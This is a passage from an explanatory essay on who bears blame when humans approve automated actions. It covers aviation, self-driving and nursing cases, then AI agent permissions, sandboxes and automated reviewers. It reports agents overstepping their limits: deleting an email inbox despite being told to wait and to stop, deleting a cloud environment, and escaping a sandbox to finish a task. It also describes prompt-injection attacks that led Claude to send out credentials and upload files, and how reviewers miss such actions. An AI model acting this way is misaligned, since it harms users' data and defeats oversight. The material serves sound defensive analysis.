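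Judged by the three questions, the pilots were partly at fault. They had a correct action available and didn't take it, but by the end they could hardly have recognised it as correct. They also couldn't refuse the task, because the autopilot returned control to them without their consent. Claims Journal reports that the appeal court held the companies solely culpable, which seems to excuse the pilots too much.

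### The Uber crash in Tempe

The evidence against the operator is stronger in Rafaela Vasquez's case. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was behind the wheel of an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to take over if something went wrong. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road.

The NTSB's official investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the journey looking down towards the phone and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's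 control tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

The investigators also found a great deal wrong at Uber:

- The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Once it determined that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and left the response to the operator.
- Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the rest.
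- About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

Vasquez had driven that route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

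The criminal cases divided responsibility much more sharply. Sheila Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another county, handled the charging decision because the local office had worked with Uber, and she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

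Vasquez could see the road and could have braked, but she chose to watch television. She was negligent, and calling her a moral crumple zone without qualification would excuse too much. But she couldn't restore the Volvo's automatic braking or the second operator. If there was an injustice, it was less that she was convicted than that no one else was.

The case also counts against part of the fifth premise, that blaming the approver distracts organisations from fixing the system. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, well before Vasquez's plea, it had turned the Volvo's braking back on, restored the second operator and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. But federal investigators were examining Uber's decisions, and the company had commissioned an outside review. A company whose agent deletes a database will often have neither,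 and it may be satisfied once it has identified the person who approved the deletion.

### RaDonda Vaught

RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. In December 2017, she went to an automated medicine cabinet for Versed, a sedative that a patient needed before a scan. She typed the first two letters, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She then used an override that gave access to more drugs, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died.

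Prosecutors had strong evidence of carelessness. The vial's cap warned that it contained a paralysing agent. Vecuronium comes as a powder that the nurse has to mix with liquid, while Versed is already a liquid. Vaught also didn't stay to monitor the patient after the injection. In 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

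Vaught admitted the mistake but said that nurses at the hospital overrode the cabinet every day, partly because of problems with a new records system. If so, her use of the override shows little about her in particular, much as clinicians' frequent dismissal of drug alerts shows little about any one of them. Reading the vial was a separate check that she fully controlled, but she couldn't change a cabinet that released a paralysing drug to someone searching for a sedative. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. Nursing organisations warned that the conviction would discourage nurses from reporting errors, and hospitals rely on those reports to find unsafe systems before they kill someone.

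She was in a position closer to a software approver's than the pilots or Vasquez were, because she faced no emergency and could have stopped to check. The cabinet's warnings also show why an override is poor evidence of a considered decision if staff need overrides for routine work.

### When the operator is using an AI agent

Disputes of this kind have begun to involve AI agents. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's cloud services had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

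Amazon disputed that account of the cause. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said AI was not to blame. The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

These accounts differ more over what to call the failure than over what happened. If Amazon is right about the permissions, the fault was in the set-up, and "user error" is a poor description unless the engineer had chosen those permissions. Neither side said publicly what the engineer saw before the deletion or whether there was a realistic chance to refuse it, so we can't tell how much blame the engineer deserved. Amazon's response, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, was more informative than its "user error" label.

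Alexey Grigorev's loss of his course database is a simpler case. He had chosen what the agent could access and had switched off its permission prompts, so he was both the operator and the person responsible for the system. It was reasonable for him to take the blame, as he did in the title of his account. In a large company, different people usually make those decisions, so the wrong person can get the blame.

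### Why the law tends to reach the operator first

An operator's mistake usually comes just before the harm, which makes it easier to prove that the mistake caused the harm. A decision about training or display design may come years earlier, with many other people's choices in between. As Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) explains, French prosecutors had to prove negligence and show how it had caused the crash. The court acquitted both companies in 2023 because prosecutors had not established the causal link.

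Rules can also assign responsibility to the operator in advance. US aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish adds that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to regain control, the autopilot has still met its standard, and the failure is treated as the pilot's. Prosecutors took a similar view in the Tempe case. Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) quotes the county attorney as saying that safety must be a driver's first priority "regardless of whatever technology might be available".

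When approvers take the blame for failures, manufacturers have a reason to keep a person involved even if that person adds little safety. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal, a form of last-moment approval. This may have been a useful check, since a driver can look in the mirror before signalling. It also meant that if the car hit another vehicle while changing lanes, the driver had authorised the move.

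Companies that sell AI agents have a similar incentive. A permission prompt takes little work to build, and after a failure it lets the seller point out that the customer approved the action. Nothing in these cases shows that a company added prompts for this reason, so the motive is only an inference. A court might give little weight to a click on a prompt that left out the crucial fact, but many disputes never reach court, and customers who blame themselves for a loss are less likely to complain.

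The same shift can happen without anyone planning it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They note that accidents can occur even when every component works as specified, because the components can interact dangerously. They argue that many current approaches to AI safety focus on single components or on users, and end up "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers and consumers.

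### Whether approvers feel responsible

People who defend approval often assume that people take a decision seriously when they are in charge of it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this assumption with 274 participants who watched videos from a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into ten problems, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

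An AI system greyed out some actions as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last round, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

Participants with a single option felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and known less about the situation. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. Participants with one option decided fastest, and they made the best decisions because the only action offered was the right one.

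The ratings of other parties are harder to interpret. All the groups held the drone's developer about equally responsible. According to the paper's summary, the same was true of the AI, but the results show a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Faas and colleagues also worry that participants treated the AI as capable of moral responsibility, which most philosophers reserve for people.

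The one-option screen resembles a permission prompt, since the person can only accept or reject the machine's proposal. Participants in that group rejected it in about 3% of decisions. Rejecting it didn't help a drone that was already in trouble, and Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. Rejecting an agent's delete command, however, normally leaves the data intact, so a software approver has a more meaningful choice and might well feel more responsible.

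The experiment had no real consequences, and it measured responsibility only through participants' own ratings. It didn't test whether people who feel responsible check more carefully, or whom outsiders would have blamed. But it suggests that an organisation can't make someone feel responsible just by putting their name beside a decision. If the approver can't influence the outcome, the organisation may end up with someone to blame who never felt in charge.

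### When the law requires a human overseer

Laws can spread this arrangement by requiring a human overseer without establishing that oversight works. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made this argument in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the policies expected people to do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and can blame the overseer when it fails.

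Green proposes instead that an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and present evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives review the proposal. His claim about people's abilities is well supported, including by most of the evidence on permission prompts. His claim about legitimacy is harder to prove because it depends on what an agency would have done without an overseer to reassure everyone.

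Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known oversight rule today, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On paper, these requirements answer much of Green's criticism, because an overseer who can't see or refuse anything would not satisfy them.

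Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. One exception is the remote identification of people from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) say in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that setting an agent's rules and limits beforehand, and then reviewing its work, could arguably count as human oversight under the Act.

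Many agents fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category for agents and regulates them according to their use. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent generally isn't, so Article 14 would probably not cover the agent in the database example.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Many guides still repeat the original timetable, so providers should take their deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act.

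### When a named approver helps

There are still serious reasons to name an approver. People may take more care when their name is on a decision, and victims need someone who has to answer for what happened. If responsibility is spread across a system, everyone can blame someone else.

Fear of consequences deters carelessness only if people expect someone to notice it. Uber banned phones in its test cars and could dismiss anyone who used one. The NTSB reports that Uber caught 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018 and fired nine of them. Vasquez still streamed a show, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. The rule may have deterred other operators, but nobody can count them. Permission prompts have the same weakness, because most careless approvals do no harm and nobody looks at them again. The fake dangerous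 commands suggested earlier as practice would also let an organisation find and retrain careless approvers before anyone is hurt.

A named approver is therefore most likely to take more care when they can see what matters, have the time and authority to refuse, and know that someone checks their decisions. A surgeon confirming which knee to operate on meets these conditions fairly well, but a developer answering the two-hundredth prompt of the day does not. If the developer can't see which database a command points at, threatening to fire them doesn't provide that information.

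Victims may want answers from the company more than from the person who clicked. The pilots of Flight 447 were dead, and families spent 17 years pursuing the companies. Insurance Journal reported that the fines equaled a few minutes of either company's revenue, but the families said that corporate reputations were at stake. After the verdict, the president of the victims' association said that the pilots had been "rehabilitated". An individual operator can rarely compensate people for a large loss and cannot stop the company from repeating it.

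Baum and colleagues suggest a way to give victims an answer without falsely blaming an approver. They argue that whoever sets an agent's task and limits should be answerable for what it does, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the earlier chance to take precautions. That person would owe an explanation to those affected, but would not necessarily deserve punishment. Baum and colleagues also distinguish failures in writing the agent's rules, in translating them into software, in the agent's compliance and in the later inspection, with a different person responsible for each.

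This would work badly if the person who set the limits had as little real control as the approver, for instance because the vendor fixed the defaults. It also requires a record of who made the earlier decisions, which companies keep less consistently than they log approval clicks. In the database example, the record would need to show who decided to let the test machine reach the live system, as well as who approved the delete command.

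## Design and permissions: limiting what the agent can do beforehand

Factory managers also have to choose between removing a danger and asking people to be careful around it. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public-health agency, ranks five ways of protecting workers. The best is to eliminate the hazard, for example by no longer using a toxic chemical. The second is to substitute something safer, and the third is to add engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation. Administrative controls, such as training and work rules, rank fourth, and protective equipment ranks last. The top three rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction", while the other two need continual effort from workers and supervisors.

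A permission prompt is closest to an administrative control, since it protects only if a person responds correctly each time. In the database example, elimination would mean giving the agent no route to the live system. Substitution would mean giving it invented customer records to practise on. A network rule that blocked the connection would be an engineering control. The CDC adds that elimination and substitution may be simplest and cheapest during design but can be the hardest to add to an existing process.

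The ranking is a general guide to physical hazards, but an agent, unlike a toxic chemical, might look for a way around a barrier. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to block.

### What each limit does

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. The most drastic version is cutting it off from live systems. A milder one is available in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which can open a folder in one of three ways: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The last would stop the agent from erasing the folder, though the agent could presumably still overwrite a file with something useless. In Codex, users can make particular files, such as those that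 hold passwords, unreadable to the agent. When a task needs an exception, OpenAI suggests a narrow rule for that command instead of wider access.

Limits on credentials (passwords and access keys) reduce what an agent can do with an account and what a thief can do with a stolen key. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code works with GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent gets a substitute credential that works only with a proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only the version of the code the user chose. It then attaches the user's real credential, which the agent never receives. Cowork similarly uses a key that is limited to one session, and the user can cancel the key without losing their own access. Neither method stops an agent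 from misusing its access during the session.

A sandbox limits which files a program can touch and which computers it can contact. Anthropic says both limits are needed because an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with open file access could change the system in ways that restore its network access. The operating system enforces the limits on every program that a command starts. A prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do, and the sandbox partly solves this problem by holding the script to the same limits whatever it contains.

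In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work but included a step to read the employee's cloud-service keys and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Anthropic argues that only a limit on file access or outgoing traffic could have stopped this, because the action matched what the user had asked for. A permission prompt would have gone to the same employee who had just pasted the instructions. Anthropic doesn't report rerunning the exercise with such limits in place, but blocking an agent from opening a file also prevents it from sending the file's contents.

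Other limits let the agent keep its access but make its actions provisional. If an agent can write emails but not send them, a bad message stays in the drafts folder unless a person sends it, though that person still has to read it first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs this idea with a weaker safeguard for medium-risk actions, which is to notify the user and allow perhaps 30 seconds to cancel before the action becomes final. That helps only a user who is watching, because the action goes ahead if they do nothing. Reversible deletion moves files to a holding area so that the user can recover them, provided the agent can't empty it. A fixed spending limit caps the total loss, although the agent can still waste money below the cap.

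### How much foresight a limit needs

A list of permitted actions requires less foresight than a list of forbidden ones, because it also blocks dangers that nobody considered. If the test machine in the database example had been able to contact only a few named computers, the agent could not have reached the live database, even though everyone had forgotten about the password. Codex works this way by default, with network access switched off.

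Even a short list of permitted destinations can allow more than its author realises. Cowork could contact only approved addresses, and one of them was Anthropic's own service, which it needs to run. An outsider showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account without contacting an unapproved address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address also approves every function available there. It now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own key.

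The company also received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user agreed to trust the folder containing it. In its experience, widely used isolation software held up well, and the failures were in parts it had built itself. Isolation also hid Cowork's activity from the security software that companies run on their computers, so a stronger boundary can make monitoring harder.

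### The inbox that an agent began deleting

These limits apply whatever the agent does, whereas an instruction to ask before acting works only if the agent follows it. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, found this in February 2026.

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to archive old email from several accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting the emails anyway. Yue told it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to its host computer and shut down its processes. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

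Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, and that she called the failure a "rookie mistake". The agent probably failed because her real inbox was too big. A model can hold only so much text at once, and when it reaches that limit, the agent's software condenses the older material. The instruction to wait may have been lost in the process, which would explain why the small test went well. This explanation comes largely from commentators, and nobody appears to have published an investigation.

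Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed only to read the inbox. With read-only access, it could have done the whole task but couldn't have deleted anything, even if it lost her instruction. A software-enforced permission prompt before each deletion would also have been more reliable than her instruction, because the agent couldn't have skipped it. Afterwards, the agent said it would save her request as a permanent rule. That would keep the rule from being condensed away, but the agent might still not follow it. Commenters also told Yue that OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop" message, so there was an enforced way to halt the agent, but a user in a hurry had to know the exact wording.

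As Wang and colleagues point out, users of many coding agents often write their rules in a text file that the agent reads, so compliance depends on the same model the rules are supposed to restrain. Ordinary software can enforce a rule such as "allow reading only in this folder" without a model having to interpret it. But most people find such rules hard to write, and automation doesn't yet solve this. One rule-generating tool that Wang and colleagues cite produced only about 71% of the rules it should have.

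Instructions can also come from people the user has never met. Agents often load "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions that developers copy from one another. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million skills and estimate that about one in seventeen contains a line that loosens human oversight, such as telling the agent to proceed without confirmation. In a hand-labelled sample, 70% of these lines applied unconditionally, rather than only in specific settings such as automated testing. Most are there for convenience and aren't malicious. The one-in-seventeen figure is approximate because the detection software missed about four in ten of these lines in a test and also flagged some lines wrongly.

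A skill like this can cancel an earlier instruction to ask. It can't remove a prompt or a boundary that software enforces, though it can suggest a way around one, such as a command option that skips the usual checks. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore recommends checking permissions in ordinary code outside the model and making the agent stop or consult someone after a refusal, so that it can't get the same result with a different tool.

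### When users write the rules themselves

The full results of Yan's August 2026 experiment are some of the best evidence against setting permissions in advance. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for one day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

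One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The last group wrote rules before starting, choosing whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or must never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated review, then a person | Wrote rules first |
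|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete most of the necessary actions, and writing rules didn't reliably save time.

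The rules did so little because most of them settled nothing. Of the 140 that participants wrote, 114 were "ask".

| Rule | Number written | Overreach actions covered | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

About 90% of the overreach that went ahead did so because a person approved it at the last moment. Participants approved 67% of the overreach that their "ask" rules sent back to them, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action.

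The experiment doesn't show why this difference arose. Part of it may be selection, since the most cautious people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But selection can't account for all of it, because more overreach also went ahead in this group overall. Participants may have relaxed because they felt their rules were protecting them, although they reported no more control than the other groups. Some also changed their minds. Participants approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said before the task that the assistant should never take.

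The clearest missed opportunity was setting private information to "never". The assistant never needed this information, so the rule would have blocked two overreach actions per person and nothing useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach instead of 40%, which is still less than the group that had to approve every action. In the other categories, "never" rules blocked a total of 11 actions that users needed.

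Yan suggests narrower rules, for example about the amount of money or the recipient. The experiment shows why spending rules are hard to get right. The necessary airport ride cost $35, and the two unwanted purchases cost $12 and $25, so a limit on each purchase that allowed the ride would have allowed all three. A total budget of $35 would have covered the ride and blocked the other purchases if the ride came first. But one of the two action orders in the design put the $12 purchase before the ride, and in that order the same budget could have left the user without a ride.

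In the automated-review group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so people were responsible for every one that went ahead. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three necessary actions, including the ride. The model judged only these 18 scripted actions, so this result isn't a fair estimate of how such a model would perform elsewhere.

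The experiment has several limits. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the gap was larger (25 points) among the 94 randomly assigned participants, though only 16 of them wrote rules. The day was short and nothing was at stake. The four categories were broad, so people may have chosen "ask" because no other option fitted. Some of the overreach was also too mild for most people to call a safety failure. For example, nearly everyone in all three groups allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight.

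The result counts against the claim that earlier controls do more, because it shows that people can have an earlier control and hardly use it. But it concerns rules that ordinary users write for themselves. Yan did not test a sandbox, a read-only account or any limit that someone else had set. The firm rules participants wrote blocked everything they covered, partly because researchers had sorted each action into the right category by hand. When software did the sorting in a separate test, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

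### How permissions widen in use

People who do set limits often loosen them later. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had let some shell commands run without a prompt, almost all of them through a very broad rule. About 5% of all users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

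These figures don't show how much risk users were taking. Bypassing the checks is reasonable inside a sandbox with nothing valuable in it, and Anthropic provides one for that purpose. The company doesn't say how many of these users, or how many of the quarter of sessions that start without checks, were working in one. The figures also supported Anthropic's case for auto mode, which ignores the broadest of these rules until the user switches to another mode.

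Permissions tend to widen because each "always allow" click saves time immediately, while the risk comes later, if at all. Wang and colleagues found no principled way to narrow them again in the products they examined. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. But 61.7% said they would never let an agent read sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full control of a computer. People could set limits like these once, as enforced settings, instead of having to remember them at every prompt.

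The survey also found that 82.2% were more willing to grant a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and some interviewees said they paid less attention there. That is sensible if the isolation works. But if the sandbox is badly set up, as Wang and colleagues believe happened when Replit's agent deleted a live database, people are less careful even though the agent can still affect systems outside it.

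The CDC says the best engineering controls are part of the original design, prevent users from interfering with them, and don't make the work harder. Claude Code's approval prompts fail the last two criteria, since users can switch them off and the prompts slow users down.

### Who should set the limits

Some limits, once set, need no further human judgement because software blocks any action that would break them. These include withheld access, sandboxes, single-purpose credentials, bans on deletion and spending caps. "Ask" rules, email drafts and cancellation periods still depend on someone paying attention. They may be worth having, but an organisation shouldn't count them as protection against careless approval.

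A sandbox can belong to either group, depending on whether the user can make exceptions. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a tired user's click can let a command out. The first version of Cowork had no such program, so it couldn't grant exceptions. Anthropic's reason for the difference is that most Claude Code users can read a shell command but most office workers can't, so it says administrators should set a boundary for office workers that is "absolute and always-on". Yan's results support this, since people without a software background mostly put off the decision and then approved the overreach.

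OpenAI follows a similar approach with its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes central settings that require everyone to use a sandbox and offer only two versions of it, one where the agent can read files and one where it can also change those in its workspace. A company-wide network policy allows expected destinations, blocks others, and requires a person's approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar one.

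An administrator who sets limits centrally knows less than the user about what a task requires, and if the limits are too tight, people will look for ways around them. The user should therefore be able to narrow the agent's access further for a particular task, but should need someone else's agreement to widen it beyond the organisation's limit. Any exception should also expire, since users rarely remove them.

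People who use agents on their own have no administrator, so the vendor's default settings matter most for them. These defaults vary widely. Wang and colleagues note that Aider, a coding agent, comes with no sandbox, while Codex starts with network access turned off, which is safer but interferes with more tasks. Yue and Grigorev were both experts, yet they lost data through access they had given their agents. A default that made them grant deletion rights explicitly might have prevented either loss, and it would have done more for less expert users.

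In the database example, setting the limit was up to whoever ran the test machine, not the developer. They could have restricted the machine's connections once, for every agent and person who used it, without knowing what any of those users would later try to do.

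## Monitoring and automated review while the agent works

An agent can do harm while staying within the limits people set for it. For example, an agent allowed to delete records from a test database could delete the wrong ones. Software can check for this while the agent works, which involves three separate jobs. An automated reviewer decides whether a single action may go ahead. A monitor follows all of the work, looking for problems that no single action reveals. A stopping mechanism halts the agent once a person or program decides it should stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also lists blocking and monitoring as separate safeguards.

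### How an automated reviewer decides

Auto mode, the reviewer in Claude Code, checks only some actions. Without review, the agent can read, search, edit files in the project folder and do anything the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to project files skip review because programmers can usually inspect and undo them later. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests, the use of outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer.

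Anthropic built the review in two stages. A model first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of real overreach. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, because it cleared some actions that the first stage had rightly blocked.

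The model applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging or searching for usable passwords. It then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It removes the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, including both also made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. But without them, the reviewer can't tell where the agent got a name or an address.

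In the database example, the reviewer would receive the developer's request and the delete command, but not the query results that led the agent to the live system. It might block the command because the address lies outside the project, or it might take "remove the duplicates" as permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

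Codex's reviewer runs only when an action needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can look up missing facts itself but rarely does.

| | Auto mode (Anthropic) | Auto-review (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading, searching and editing project files | Actions that need approval, mostly to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Reviewer's input | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
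| After a block | The agent tries a safer route or asks the user | The agent tries a safer route or asks the user |
| After repeated blocks | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The current turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| User's power to override | None within auto mode for some actions, such as sending secrets outside | One retry of the exact action, which the reviewer can refuse again |

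If auto mode reaches its limit on blocks and no person is there to ask, Claude Code ends the session.

Trębacz and colleagues show how the sandbox and the reviewer divide the work, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have produced a permission prompt under manual approval. The reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in three. The sandbox therefore prevented far more prompts than the reviewer did. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises customers to adjust the boundary first by adding narrow exceptions.

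### The companies' own results

Besides the tester experiment, Anthropic compared manually approved and automatically reviewed sessions from real use in May and June 2026. According to Anthropic's announcement, a model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, scoring each from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones.

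These are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing the modes' overall rates of serious harm also requires their flagging rates, which Anthropic doesn't give. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flag 1,000 from each. Serious harm then occurs in 63 manual sessions and 24 auto mode sessions. If the systems instead flag 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of those contain serious harm, which is more than in manual mode. The totals are equal when the systems flag auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

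One reason to expect the rates to differ is that auto mode lets an agent work for longer without interruption, so each session may contain more to flag. The safety systems may also flag a session because of a command that the reviewer blocked, and such harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage without making anyone safer. On the other hand, a longer session has more chances to go wrong, so auto mode's advantage might be larger per hour of work than in these figures.

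Some of the harm under manual approval may also have come from commands that ran without a prompt because users had set broad "allow" rules, which auto mode ignores. Finally, the grader was a model, and it could miss the same harms that the reviewer misses. The result supports the same conclusion as the tester experiment, but only modestly.

In a harder test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic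 had already studied, so the results on the second set are better evidence that the improvement would carry over to new attacks.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks bypassed, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's system, since attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, although the sandbox may account for part of that difference. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

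### What independent tests found

The worst results come from tasks where the user's request doesn't state its limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 such tasks in software operations, including cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. They ran the tasks in Claude Code and checked each action that changed something against an answer key. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions. More than a third of all the actions never reached the reviewer, mostly because they were edits to project files. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those out of scope and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these deliberately ambiguous tasks differ from the workload behind Anthropic's 17%, so their results don't contradict that figure.

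*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent.

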